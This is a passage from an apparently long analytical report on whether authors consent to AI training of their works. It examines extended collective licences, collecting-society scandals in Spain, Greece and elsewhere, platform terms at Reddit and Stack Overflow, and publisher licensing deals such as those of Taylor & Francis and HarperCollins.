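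The same directive is stricter when libraries and museums want to share books that are no longer on sale, without making money from them. Information about the licence must appear on a single EU website at least six months in advance. It must also be publicised in other countries if there is evidence that this would reach the authors better. Licences generally can't cover collections that come mostly from a country outside the EU, unless the society represents rights holders from that country. Article 12 contains none of these rules, although commercial AI training could affect far more foreign authors than a library's website.

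Axhamn mentions commentators who think that Nordic licences breach the Berne Convention's ban on formalities, because an author has to file an objection to keep control of her work. Supporters answer that she keeps her copyright and the licence only manages it. *Soulier and Doke* gives them some support, since the Court condemned the demand for proof of ownership but not the need to object as such. Having to file one short form in one country is probably acceptable. But Article 12 licences are national, so if all 27 member states adopted one, an author who wanted to refuse everywhere might have to object 27 times, in many languages.

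Developers have complaints as well. Those that already have deals with publishers could pay twice for the same books, and would need a separate licence in each country where they train. A licence that covers only copying for training also wouldn't protect them if the finished model reproduced a passage word for word. That gap helps the novelist, because she could still sue over the output.

### Leaving a finished model

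Article 12 lets an outsider leave "at any time", which works for a radio station or a website but is harder to apply to AI. If she leaves before a model is trained, the developer can delete her book from the collection. After training, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model has learned from it. The only reliable way to do that is to retrain the model without the book, which would be extremely expensive for one novel.

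Spain's ten-day rule required the developer to exclude an objecting author's works from the licensed use, but the draft didn't explain how that would work for models already on the market, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog article on collective licensing. On a narrow reading, the rule only kept the works out of later training runs, but a literal reading might have required a developer to withdraw or retrain its model within weeks because one author had objected. Few developers would buy a licence on those terms.

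The three-year limit has the same weakness, because a developer could train a model in the first month, let the licence expire, and go on selling the model. The draft didn't provide for this either. A rule that charged developers for as long as they used the model would at least give outsiders a continuing share.

Vázquez Esteban concludes that authors need a way to object before training begins, since the right to object is otherwise meaningless. A law could require the developer to announce the date of each training run at least six months ahead. The society would collect objections until shortly before that date, and the developer would have to check the final list before starting. This would slow developers down, and an author who learned about the licence after the deadline could still only ask for money.

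## How have collecting societies failed the people they represent?

An author who can't remove her book from a finished model can still claim a share of the licence money, if the society that sold the licence pays the right people. Societies haven't always done so. The documented failures come from television, photocopying and music streaming, where societies usually had some record of what people used. A society dividing AI money has no such record, so its members are less likely to notice a bad distribution.

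### Night-time television in Spain

SGAE, the Spanish music society, collects royalties from television channels and divides them among the members whose music the channels play. In an alleged scheme that people in the industry called "the Wheel", some members registered new works, often light reworkings of pieces long out of copyright, and television executives agreed to air them regularly late at night, according to Complete Music Update. The registrations often named the stations as publishers, so the stations shared the royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers warn Spanish society they’ll dump it*.

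Night-time music reportedly took 70% of the money SGAE received from television while reaching barely 1% of the audience, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish collection society SGAE, plagued by corruption claims, kicked out*. If so, a night-time viewer earned rights holders about 230 times as much as a viewer at other times. The head of Warner/Chappell in Spain complained that the publisher's repertoire received about 1% of the money.

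CNMC's *Tarifas Propiedad Intelectual Atresmedia / Mediaset* (2023), a decision by Spain's competition authority, describes the broadcasters Atresmedia and Mediaset as both users of SGAE's music and, through their publishing arms, holders of rights that SGAE managed. A company in that position can recover part of its licence fee by airing music it publishes.

SGAE had tried to limit this by offering the channels Antena 3 and Telecinco discounts if they restricted how many works from their own publishing arms they aired. According to CNMC's *SGAE Autores* (2015), competition investigators treated the offer as a possible abuse of SGAE's dominant position, and proposed closing the case after SGAE made commitments to address their concerns. A society with a near-monopoly can't freely use its prices to discipline a customer, even for a good reason.

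Police raided the Spanish collecting society SGAE in 2017 and reportedly detained 18 people. In February 2020, Advanced Television reported that a Spanish court was investigating 14 channels over a possible €100 million in royalties misattributed between 2006 and 2011, as well as allegations that rights holders had bribed producers.

Pressure from abroad did more to change SGAE's rules. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, gave SGAE 17 recommendations in April 2018. Little had changed a year later, according to CISAC, and in May 2019 its member societies voted by a 90% majority to expel SGAE temporarily. *Deadlock at SGAE as general assembly fails to vote* (Legrand, 2019) reported that 62.8% of SGAE's voters backed reforms the following month, too few to pass them. SGAE eventually capped royalties for night-time music at 20% and began work on discounting music that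 viewers can't hear. It rejoined in March 2021, according to CISAC (2021).

A similar scheme could be easier to run with AI money. Suppose a developer pays a music society €10 million for 1 million songs, and the society plans to pay €10 a song. One member uses a music generator to make 50,000 tracks and registers them in time for the payout. If the society counts them, each song earns €9.52 and he collects about €476,000. Everyone else loses about 48 cents a song, too little for most members to investigate.

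Most societies have no dedicated way to check whether a submitted work is AI-generated and rely on what rights holders declare, according to the Council of the European Union's 2025 questionnaire summary. To avoid paying for works generated by a model trained on its catalogue, a society could pay only for works registered before the developer received that catalogue. A developer that owns a music publisher would be harder to deal with, because it would both pay into the fund and draw from it.

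### The Greek society that lost its licence

AEPI, founded in 1930, was the oldest and most powerful collecting society in Greece. It managed composers' rights, but it was a family-run company that could operate for profit. After artists protested in 2015, the culture minister ordered an audit, according to To Vima. AEPI refused to cooperate with the accountants, and the ministry fined it in June 2016.

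Ernst & Young's findings came out in February 2017. Wolters Kluwer's *The adventures and misadventures of the implementation of the Directive* gives the main figures:

- AEPI had not allocated €42.5 million that it owed to members.
- It had lost €11.3 million between 2011 and 2014.
- Its debts exceeded its assets by about €19.9 million.
- It had kept €1.6 million in commission on foreign works, and spent €1.2 million of that on its own music records.

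AEPI's managing director earned €635,000 a year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Greece’s music rights sector in turmoil*. High pay alone doesn't show theft, but composers didn't control the company and so had little power to challenge the salary. *To Vima* suggests that the tax revenue from AEPI's large turnover discouraged governments from intervening.

The government appointed a temporary commissioner in April 2017 and revoked AEPI's licence in 2018, and AEPI then went bankrupt. The Hellenic Copyright Organization, which helps the culture ministry supervise Greek societies, includes the revocation in its list of sanctions. In a separate competition case, the Hellenic Competition Commission (2022) set AEPI's fine at zero because of a legal ceiling.

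Removing AEPI didn't get composers paid. Many businesses stopped paying for music after the audit, and in 2018 the culture ministry set up its own unit to take over collection. A year later the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance complained to the European Commission that creators in Greece still couldn't get their performance income (Grace, 2019).

AI licences could make it easier for a society to hold on to money for years. A developer may pay a single sum without listing the works it used, so the society needs time to decide how to divide it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the society is carefully working out a distribution formula or using the money to cover its own losses. This is easier to tell if the society keeps the money in a separate account, reports the balance and sets a date for paying it out.

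### Money that nobody claims

Even an honest society collects some money for rights holders it can't find. Australia's Copyright Agency collects fees from schools, universities and governments for copying under a statutory licence. In April 2017, newspapers reported that it had built up a fund of about 15 million Australian dollars to campaign on copyright law, partly from money it had collected for rights holders and never paid out. The agency wanted to resist a broader exception like American fair use, which could have cut licence income.

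The agency defended the fund as a way to protect rights holders' income, and many of its members probably agreed with the campaign. But the people whose unclaimed money went into the fund had not asked for it. Some of them, such as teachers who had put worksheets online for anyone to copy, may have supported a broader copyright exception. Even if nobody took any of the money for themselves, the agency failed to represent these people accurately. The Australian government later reviewed the code of conduct for collecting societies, a mild response compared with what happened to AEPI.

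In the United States, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which began licensing in 2021 under a 2018 law, received about $424 million in past royalties that streaming services hadn't matched to songwriters or publishers. The law requires the collective to look for the owners and to hold unclaimed money for at least three years. It can then distribute what is left among known copyright owners by market share.

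Market share is a poor way to estimate who is owed unmatched royalties. Large publishers employ people to register songs correctly, so unmatched money is more likely to belong to independent or foreign songwriters. If a publisher with 25% of the market receives 25% of the unmatched pool, songwriters outside its catalogue probably earned much of that money. Publishers must pass at least half of what they receive on to their songwriters. They also hold 10 of the 14 voting seats on the collective's board, although songwriters fill half of the committee that oversees unclaimed royalties.

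A licence for AI training could produce far more unclaimed money, particularly if a law extended it to authors who aren't members of the collecting society. Members would gain if the society shared that money among the authors it had found, as with Spain's draft decree. The society could also spend the money on lobbying for a wider AI licence, and authors who would have refused training would then be funding that campaign.

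Returning the money to the developer would create a different bad incentive, because the developer would then pay less for works whose authors can't be traced. It seems better to let an independent body spend a fixed share on tracing people and hold the rest for late claims. Anything left after that could fund grants open to non-members.

### What publishers may take

Authors and publishers often belong to the same society, but their interests conflict when it divides the money. In Belgium, publishers received half of the compensation that the society Reprobel collected for photocopying. Hewlett-Packard, whose printers were subject to the levy, challenged the system. In November 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a state may not give publishers part of the authors' compensation without requiring them to ensure that authors benefit from it, at least indirectly.

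The German collecting society VG Wort had been passing up to half of similar income to publishers. Martin Vogel, an author of academic works, sued it. In April 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort could pay this money only to holders of the rights behind it, and that being a publisher was not enough to qualify. VG Wort then had to reclaim several years of payments.

Publishers soon won much of this back through legislation. Article 16 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states give publishers a share, and a 2021 German law restored one while normally reserving at least two-thirds for authors. So although VG Wort's old split broke the law at the time, legislators didn't regard paying publishers as wrong in itself. Publishers edit and finance books, and a single society can bargain with printer manufacturers for both authors and publishers.

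VG Wort's members had approved its distribution rules in a vote that included publishers, so voting didn't protect authors from an unlawful split. The two rulings concerned compensation for copying that the law already allowed, whereas payment under an AI licence is usually for permission. A publisher that has acquired an author's training rights can properly claim money for them.

Nobody can measure how much of a book's value for training comes from the author's sentences and how much from the publisher's editing. On a €1 million licence, cutting authors' share from two-thirds to half would cost them about €167,000. Authors and publishers could vote separately on the split, so that both groups would have to agree to it. Authors would also need to know which rights they had already signed away, or publishers could claim most of the money before the vote began.

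### Who can vote, and who can leave

At GEMA, the German music collecting society, only members in the "ordinary" class vote in the general assembly in their own right. A composer has typically needed to earn at least €30,000 from GEMA over five years to become an ordinary member. In the early 2010s, ordinary members made up about 5% of the membership and received about 65% of the payouts. A few dozen elected delegates represented everyone else.

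There is a reasonable argument for limiting hobbyists' voting power. Tens of thousands of hobbyists who earn €20 a year from GEMA could otherwise outvote professional composers who live on its royalties, on rules that barely affect the hobbyists. GEMA also has composers, lyricists and publishers vote as separate groups on major changes, which stops one profession from overruling the others.

The argument is weaker for AI. In 2024 GEMA proposed a licence that would charge AI companies 30% of their net income. If GEMA divided that money in the same proportions as its payouts in the early 2010s, ordinary members would receive, on average, about 35 times as much as other members. But past earnings mostly reflect how often people hear a song, and developers usually remove duplicates before training, so a hit and an obscure song may each enter the training data once. The people with the most votes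 on how to divide the money would gain from a formula based on past earnings.

CISAC also required SGAE to end discriminatory practices in the election of its board and supervisory board before readmitting it. Discriminatory treatment of rights holders had been one of the grounds for expelling SGAE, according to CISAC (2019).

Members who can't outvote the leadership can still move some of their rights elsewhere, if their contracts allow it. Rival rights managers complained that SGAE's statutes and contracts obliged members to hand over all their rights. Spain's competition authority investigated from 2017 and fined SGAE €2,949,660 in May 2019 for abusing its dominant position. A national court annulled the fine because it found that SGAE was no longer dominant in managing audiovisual authors' rights by 2018. The Supreme Court has now overturned that ruling and sent the case back for a new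 judgment, so the fine is still undecided (Santos, 2026, *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE*).

The same tie could force AI licences on members. A songwriter who needs a society to collect her radio royalties might have to accept AI training as well, like the photographers who relied on newspaper income. Big rights holders can leave more easily because they can negotiate with broadcasters themselves. In 2018 the three major music publishers and peermusic asked to withdraw their catalogues from SGAE.

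### What the EU directive requires

The EU adopted its 2014 directive on collective management partly because of complaints about secrecy and abuse. Its main safeguards are these:

- **Members' assembly.** Members decide on the statutes, the distribution rules, the deductions and the use of money that the society can't distribute. States may allow limits on voting according to how long someone has been a member or how much she has received, if the limits are fair and proportionate.
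- **Supervision from inside.** A body within the society monitors the managers, who must declare conflicts of interest every year.
- **Deductions.** Management fees may not exceed justified and documented costs, and the society must account for rights holders' money separately from its own.
- **Payment.** The society normally has nine months after the end of the financial year to pay out what it collected.
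- **Unclaimed sums.** The society must try to find missing rights holders and publish lists of works whose owners it hasn't found. After three years it may treat the money as non-distributable, and the members' assembly then decides how to use it.
- **Reports.** An annual, audited report must cover costs, deductions and money not yet paid.
- **Outside supervision.** Each state must have an authority that can act on complaints and impose sanctions.

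Some of these rules address the old scandals directly. AEPI would have had to disclose its unpaid €42.5 million in an annual report and explain the delay. Spain's 2019 law implementing the directive describes the new internal control body as a way for members to hold managers to account (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2019). Greece went further, with fines of up to €200,000, a 20% cap on management costs and a power to appoint commissioners.

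The rules fit income from AI licences less well. The nine-month deadline has an exception for objective reasons, such as missing reports from users or trouble matching works to owners, and almost every AI licence could qualify. The members' assembly controls unclaimed money, but most of the people it belongs to are not at the meeting. Unless national law limits how the money can be used, an assembly could vote for something like the Australian fund.

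A members' vote can also fail to remove a bad rule when the people who profit from it have enough votes to block reform. A reform meant to bring SGAE into line with the directive and CISAC's demands failed in June 2019, when more than a third of voters did not support it.

### How supervisors use their powers

In response to the Council's questionnaire, member states reported that inefficient distribution was among the most common breaches their supervisors had found. In some cases, a society hadn't done enough to find the people it owed. Supervisors also found excessive deductions for running costs and for social and cultural projects, late reports, and websites that didn't match internal documents.

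Several states reported no breaches, but that is weak evidence of good conduct because only a few states carry out audits in the strict sense. Two said they had never used their power to audit societies, and one of these explained that audits cost money and no rights holder had complained. But authors can't complain about a missing share of the money from a licence they have never heard of.

Annual reports don't reliably fill the gap. Supervisors complained of inconsistent figures, late publication and superficial explanations that hid management failures. They also objected that societies don't have to mention warnings and sanctions in these reports, so a member could read one without learning that the state had fined the society. Some supervisors lacked staff with accounting skills.

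Many states had never sanctioned a society, and the fines that states reported ranged from €800 to €880,000. Spain's culture ministry fined SGAE €100,000 in 2020 for repeatedly failing to hand over information, which no Spanish society had done before, according to Panorama Audiovisual (2020). In 2025, SGAE collected that much on average every two hours or slightly longer.

Supervisors say that a warning is usually enough, and this may be true for late paperwork. But a warning works because the supervisor could do something worse, and the harshest sanction, revoking a society's licence, is hard to use. Revoking AEPI's licence interrupted composers' income. Greece's culture minister also provisionally revoked the licence of another music society, Autodiaxeirisi, in 2019, but an Athens court annulled the decision in 2023 and an appeal court upheld the annulment in 2025.

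For AI licences, regular checks would matter more than large fines. Each year, a supervisor could draw 500 works at random from a licensed catalogue and check whether the society had traced and paid the rights holders. If it had failed to do so for 100 works, its failure rate across the catalogue would be about 20%, give or take three or four points. The society's total payments don't measure this, because the total would be the same if the members it knew had received everyone else's share.

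States and societies were split almost evenly on whether societies should disclose more. Some suggested that societies list their contracts with the big platforms, but one society said more disclosure could weaken it in negotiations with technology companies. That is a fair concern while a price is being negotiated, but once a society has signed a training licence, it has less reason to hide the total price from the members whose work it licensed.

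### The case for the societies

The scandals make collecting societies look worse than most of them are. SGAE paid €360 million to 97,415 authors and composers in 2025, according to CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*, and kept 16.57% in administration fees. The average payment was about €3,700, although a few large earners probably received much of the total. Some states reported that societies' running costs stay below 10% of revenue, while smaller and newer societies tend to cost more.

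Reform can also work. CISAC expelled the Indian music society IPRS in 2016 and readmitted it after a two-year reform programme. CISAC later described IPRS as one of the world's fastest-growing societies by royalties collected. Societies pay each other royalties for foreign music, so they have a financial reason to police one another. Most publishers and technology companies have no such reason to police each other.

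But those who forced change at SGAE had unusual resources. The major publishers could compare what broadcasters aired with what SGAE paid, and foreign societies could threaten to cut ties with it. Even then, CISAC didn't readmit SGAE until ten years after the last of the payments under criminal investigation. There is no public log of which songs trained a model, so a publisher that suspected a flaw in a society's formula for sharing AI income would have little to compare its payment with. A society could get much of the missing evidence by requiring developers, as a condition of the licence, to give it a list of the works they used.

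Small creators could rarely get a better deal on their own. A songwriter owed €100 would keep about €83 after a fee like SGAE's. If she bargained alone, the cost of asking her permission could use up much of that money, and the developer would probably leave her out. Large rights holders that license directly don't necessarily pay creators either, as most of the major data deals showed. A songwriter in a badly run society can at least demand an account of her royalties and vote or complain about the result, but one whose publisher has sold the same rights may have only her contract to rely on.

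## Do platform terms and publishing contracts count as consent?

Unlike collecting societies, which claim to act for their members, platforms and publishers mostly argue that contributors already gave them the rights by accepting terms of service or signing a publishing contract. On this view, they can sell those rights like anything else they own. This argument holds only if the contract covered AI training and the contributor had a fair chance to know it.

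### What a user gives away

Someone who posts a comment on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, keeps the copyright but grants Reddit a licence that is "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". She can still publish the comment elsewhere, but she can't take the permission back, and Reddit doesn't have to pay her. Reddit can also pass the permission on to an AI developer and charge for it. She also waives any claim to attribution.

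The version of the agreement that took effect in September 2024 lists training AI models as an example of what the licence allows. The version of 1 July 2026 kept that example, according to Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting old posts.

X, formerly Twitter, trains its own AI on users' posts under its terms. In 2025, after Elon Musk's AI company xAI acquired it, X barred outside developers from using its content to train language models without a deal, according to AllMind AI's *X changes its terms to bar training of AI models*.

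A user who accepts a platform's terms grants it a permission, but doesn't make it her agent. She can't instruct or dismiss it, and it has no duty to get her a good price.

Users also can't grant rights they don't have. Reddit makes them promise that they own whatever they post, but they often paste in other people's poems, photographs and news articles. If a user posts a poem without asking the poet, a developer that buys the thread from Reddit doesn't have the poet's permission to use it.

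### Reddit's deal with Google

In January 2024 Reddit signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years and expected at least $66.4 million of that in the first year, according to PYMNTS. Its deal with Google is reportedly worth $60 million a year (The Record).

Divided among Reddit's roughly 100 million daily users, $66.4 million is about 66 cents each. If Reddit had paid it all to the million heaviest posters, each would have received about $66. Most users therefore aren't missing much money, but they can't refuse without deleting their posts or leaving. Reddit's chief legal officer argues that the licensing agreements let it enforce users' "right to delete your content" and protect their privacy (Fortune, 2025). That is a real advantage over a developer that scrapes the site and has promised nothing. But deleting a comment also removes it for readers, so a patient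 who wrote a useful account of a rare illness can't withhold it from AI developers without also withholding it from other patients.

Volunteer moderators, who write and enforce each forum's rules, are probably the people best placed to speak for Reddit's communities. Reddit's agreement forbids them to make deals with third parties on behalf of their forums without Reddit's written approval. Without it, the moderators of AskHistorians, for example, couldn't license their forum's answers to a university or agree with Google to exempt the forum from Reddit's own deal. Sarah Gilbert, who helps run AskHistorians and studies online communities at Cornell University, said in 2024 that most people had no idea anyone was using their data (ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*).

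Investors have more influence. In July 2026 Reddit was debating whether to renew the Google deal, because it was losing visitors to AI answers in search results and the money no longer seemed enough, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google por culpa de la IA* (2026). Its shares then fell 21% when it reported quarterly results without announcing any new AI deals (The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026)). Sales that quarter were $805 million, and at that rate the Google money is about 2% of revenue. This is hardly capture, since Reddit belongs to its shareholders and never promised to serve users' wishes about training.

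### The Stack Overflow protest

Programmers have answered one another's questions on Stack Overflow without pay for more than 15 years. On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would use this material to improve its models and would credit the community when ChatGPT displayed it. The archive then held more than 59 million questions and answers (OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024)).

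Some Stack Overflow users tried to remove their work. The site let them edit answers but not delete them, so they replaced their best ones with protest messages. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, one user said moderators restored his text within an hour and suspended him for seven days. On a sister site, staff told moderators to suspend first offenders for 30 days without a warning. Under the company's terms, users "cannot revoke permission" to publish and use what they have posted.

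Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. Three hundred would be three in every million. The small number is poor evidence that the others approved, because most users probably came only to read, and anyone who joined the protest risked a suspension. Under Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, silence doesn't count if objecting has extremely bad consequences. A week's suspension is hardly that bad, but the protest achieved nothing, which is a good reason for others not to join.

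The company had a fair complaint. Overwriting an answer hurts the next programmer who needs it, and other people had often helped improve the answer. Contributors had also published their answers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. Reuse was part of the site's appeal. The protesters could reply that they had agreed to reuse with credit, which a trained model mostly can't give.

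The company could have addressed both complaints by leaving the answers on the site and filtering the objectors' work out of what it supplied to OpenAI.

### Does the platform control the post?

If a platform holds only a non-exclusive licence, it is unclear why it should be able to stop others from copying users' posts. X Corp., whose terms forbid scraping, faced this problem when it sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells data from public websites. In May 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit, reasoning that X was trying to set up a "private copyright system" to rival the one Congress enacted (Skadden (2024)).

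After X amended its complaint, Alsup's order of 26 November 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, in the Northern District of California, explained the conflict in more detail. Federal law lets the author of a post decide who may copy it, and X had conceded that its users could license their posts to Bright Data. A ban on scraping would override that choice. It would also prevent copying that fair use allows, and copying of bare facts, such as lists of followers, that copyright leaves free to everyone. Alsup wrote that X was happy for others to copy users' posts "so long as it gets paid".

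X could have avoided the problem by taking ownership of the posts, but Alsup pointed out that this would endanger platforms' legal protection from liability for what their users publish, according to Courthouse News. Platforms therefore want enough rights to sell posts without becoming liable for them.

The ruling did not establish a general right to scrape. Alsup let X continue with claims that Bright Data had used fake accounts and overloaded its servers. Another judge in the same district has since been more receptive to a platform. On 30 March 2026 Trina Thompson ruled that copyright law didn't displace Reddit's claims against the AI developer Anthropic, because they rested on more than copying, including claims that Anthropic had breached the user agreement and bypassed technical safeguards. She sent the case back to a state court, as Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims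 Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) explains. She did not decide whether Reddit's claims were valid, and Anthropic disputes them.

A user who objects to training gains little under either judge's approach. Under Alsup's, she holds the right to stop others copying her comment, but she would have to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing, and the case would cost far more than the comment is worth. Under Thompson's, the platform may be able to block developers and so charge them for access. Either way, a developer with a licence from Reddit can cite the permission she gave when she signed up.

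### Hardly anyone reads the terms

Lawyers call the click on "I agree" assent, and in the United States it usually makes a binding contract if the terms were reasonably visible. People rarely know what they are assenting to. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

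*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) reports an experiment in which Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a new social network the researchers had invented. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and others let NameDrop share their data with the National Security Agency and with employers. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses and 93% accepted the terms.

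Some students may have noticed the clause about the child and taken it for a joke, and people joining a real network might take more care. But the software study observed real shoppers, and they read even less.

Telling users to read more would be unreasonable. If each of Reddit's 130 million daily users spent 15 minutes reading its terms, that would take 32.5 million hours, more than twice the staff time estimated earlier for clearing a collection of 5 million works. Asking for permission through terms of service seems to take little effort because the work is left to users, who don't do it.

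In 1960 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that people who sign a standard form agree to the main bargain and also give "blanket assent" to terms they haven't read, as long as those terms are reasonable and don't undermine the bargain. A person who joins Reddit in 2026 has probably heard that AI companies train on sites like it, and she gets a free service in return, so one can fairly argue that training is now part of the bargain. This is much harder to argue for someone who joined in 2010 to discuss gardening.

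### Old posts and new terms

Suppose this gardener posted 2,000 comments between 2010 and 2015 and never came back. Reddit treats anyone who uses the site as accepting its current agreement, but she no longer uses the site. She has never seen the sentence about AI, which Reddit added after securing its first licensing contracts.

In a report to the State of California, Reddit described the new sentence as an example of the scope of the licence that users grant. Whether or not the old licence covered training, this doesn't amount to asking the gardener for permission. If the old licence did cover training, the new sentence gave Reddit no new rights, and Reddit is relying on a broad clause that she accepted before anyone sold comments to AI developers. If it didn't, a sentence that Reddit published nine years after she left can't supply her permission.

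American law gives some protection against silent changes to terms. In 2007 the federal appeal court that covers California ruled that a phone company couldn't bind a customer to a new contract merely by posting it on its website. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, warned in February 2024 that companies that quietly rewrite their terms to permit AI training could be breaking the law. It also began asking about Reddit's data licensing. Reddit said it did not believe it had "engaged in any unfair or deceptive trade practice".

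Even when a platform gives notice, the conditions for counting silence as consent are hard to meet. Users who open an email about new terms learn of the change, but the usual way to object is to close the account. Someone who runs her business through a Facebook page, or whose only contact with other patients is a Reddit forum, loses a lot by objecting. Closing the account doesn't help people who have already left, because their old posts usually stay up.

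### Objecting instead of consenting

European law treats many posts as both personal data and copyright works, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one basis, but it must be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give, and silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Few platforms could meet that standard for AI training.

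Another basis, called legitimate interest, doesn't require consent. The company must have a lawful purpose, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The company makes this assessment itself, and a regulator or court checks it only afterwards, if at all. The people concerned have a right to object.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose legitimate interest as its legal basis. It paused its European plans in June 2024 after resistance from regulators and campaigners, then began training on adults' public posts in late May 2025. In the weeks before, it sent users a link to an objection form in its apps and by email. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop the training, partly because users could object or make their posts private. LinkedIn started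 training AI on European members' data in November 2025, unless they opted out in their settings.

Meta's objection form meets Simmons's conditions better than Reddit's terms do, because users had about six weeks' notice and could object without losing their accounts. Meta came closer to getting consent than companies that claim to have it, although Meta itself makes no such claim.

Meta's approach fell well short of consent. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 German Meta users, commissioned by the privacy group noyb, only 7% wanted the company to use their data for AI. Noyb campaigns against Meta's practices, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most users would not want this. People without an account may also appear in a friend's public photographs, and nobody notified them.

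Brazil's data protection authority was tougher at first. In July 2024 it banned Meta from training on Brazilians' posts and set a daily fine of 50,000 reais for breaches, ABC News reported. It lifted the ban the following month, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object.

Legitimate interest covers only the use of personal data. Meta's permission to copy a user's holiday story still comes from the licence in its terms.

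### Taylor & Francis and its authors

Academic authors often give up far more rights than forum users do, because many sign over the whole copyright to their publisher. When that publisher licenses a book for AI training, it does so as the copyright owner.

Informa, the parent company of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, disclosed a deal with Microsoft in a trading update in May 2024. The deal was worth more than $10 million in the first year, with further payments over the next three years. Authors complained that nobody had told them about it, let them opt out or promised them extra money (The Bookseller). Ruth Clemens, a lecturer in English literature, heard about it by word of mouth.

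Janet Salmons, who has three books with the company's Routledge imprint, wrote to ask about it. An editor replied that licensing was part of a publisher's job and that the standard contracts didn't let authors opt out of a specific use. The company later told her that it had already supplied her books to two AI companies, with "no possibility of withdrawing" them. In *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI*, Salmons (2024) objects that she signed before large language models existed and would never have agreed to this use.

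Taylor & Francis' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that supplying good scholarship for AI training helps everyone who uses the models, because models trained on unreliable web pages make more mistakes. The publisher also says it limits word-for-word reproduction and pays royalties according to each author's contract. Most journal authors gain little from that last promise, because their contracts don't usually provide for royalties.

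Some academics are less troubled. Thomas Lancaster, a computing researcher at Imperial College London, would rather see Microsoft buy licences than take whatever it can find, though he thinks publishers should be clearer about what authors sign away (Times Higher Education).

A signed copyright assignment is better evidence of consent than a click, because the author knew she was giving up control of a particular work. Lawyers have long understood that an owner can use a work in new ways, so Taylor & Francis probably owns the training rights under most of its contracts. But agreeing to give up control of a work isn't the same as agreeing to its use in training. A junior researcher signs because she needs publications to get a job, and publishers rarely negotiate the terms with her.

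Taylor & Francis could also have asked its authors, as MIT Press did the same year. It has contact details for anyone it pays royalties, and it could have left out those who objected and still had a great deal to sell.

### HarperCollins asks title by title

Novelists and popular non-fiction writers usually license particular formats to a publisher and keep all other rights. The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors* argues that AI training is one of those rights, because permission to publish a book, or to license translations and extracts, doesn't include permission to train a model on it. The Guild accepts that some academic contracts transfer all rights, but still considers it unethical to license those books for training without asking the author.

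HarperCollins acted in line with the Authors Guild's position. In November 2024 it wrote to thousands of authors about licensing selected older non-fiction books to an AI developer, and it included a book only if the author agreed. The developer would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher. HarperCollins paid the author's half directly instead of setting it against an advance (Publishers Weekly (2024)). The developer agreed not to scrape pirate sites and to limit outputs to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*.

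This is about as clear as consent gets for a large collection, but many writers still disliked it. Daniel Kibblesmith posted the offer for his picture book *Santa's Husband* with the comment "Abominable". He said he would probably accept a billion dollars, enough never to need to work again, since he thought the technology was heading toward leaving him without work (Fortune (2024)). He was able to refuse, as the procedure intended. The book also has an illustrator, A.P. Quach, so his agreement alone wouldn't have covered the pictures.

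HarperCollins asked authors to decide without naming the buyer. Robert Gottlieb, who chairs the literary agency Trident Media Group, told *Publishers Weekly* that most of his authors were uneasy, largely for this reason. Bloomberg reported that the buyer was Microsoft, but authors couldn't be sure. An author might be willing to help a medical software firm but not a company she was suing. Gottlieb also wondered what a three-year term means when nobody can untrain a model.

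Another disagreement was over how to split the money. The Guild thinks authors should normally get 75% to 85%, which on this deal would be $3,750 to $4,250 a book instead of $2,500. The association of American literary agents reminded its members that in the early days of e-books, one royalty rate quickly became the industry standard. An author can refuse an offer, but she can't easily change a rate that thousands of others have already accepted.

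### Publishers that want to be the only seller

Other publishers have started adding AI clauses to their contracts, which addresses Salmons's complaint that her agreement predated such clauses. Authors can still give up more than they realise when a clause is explicit. In November 2025 two German law professors published a critique of new clauses from C.H.BECK, a leading German legal publisher. One clause gives the publisher the exclusive right to process a text in its own AI applications, and another allows only the publisher to use the text for automated analysis (Grünberger and Hornung (2025), in *Diskussionspapier zu den Auswirkungen weitreichender Klauseln in Verlagsverträgen*).

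Exclusivity restricts the author too. Grünberger and Hornung argue that the first clause would stop a professor from using a chatbot to draft lecture slides from her own article, and the second would stop her from offering it to a non-commercial project such as Apertus, an open Swiss language model. She also promises not to reserve the analysis rights for herself, so the publisher decides whether anybody else may train on the article. Reddit's licence prevents users from refusing Reddit's customers, while C.H.BECK's clauses also prevent authors from giving permission to anyone else.

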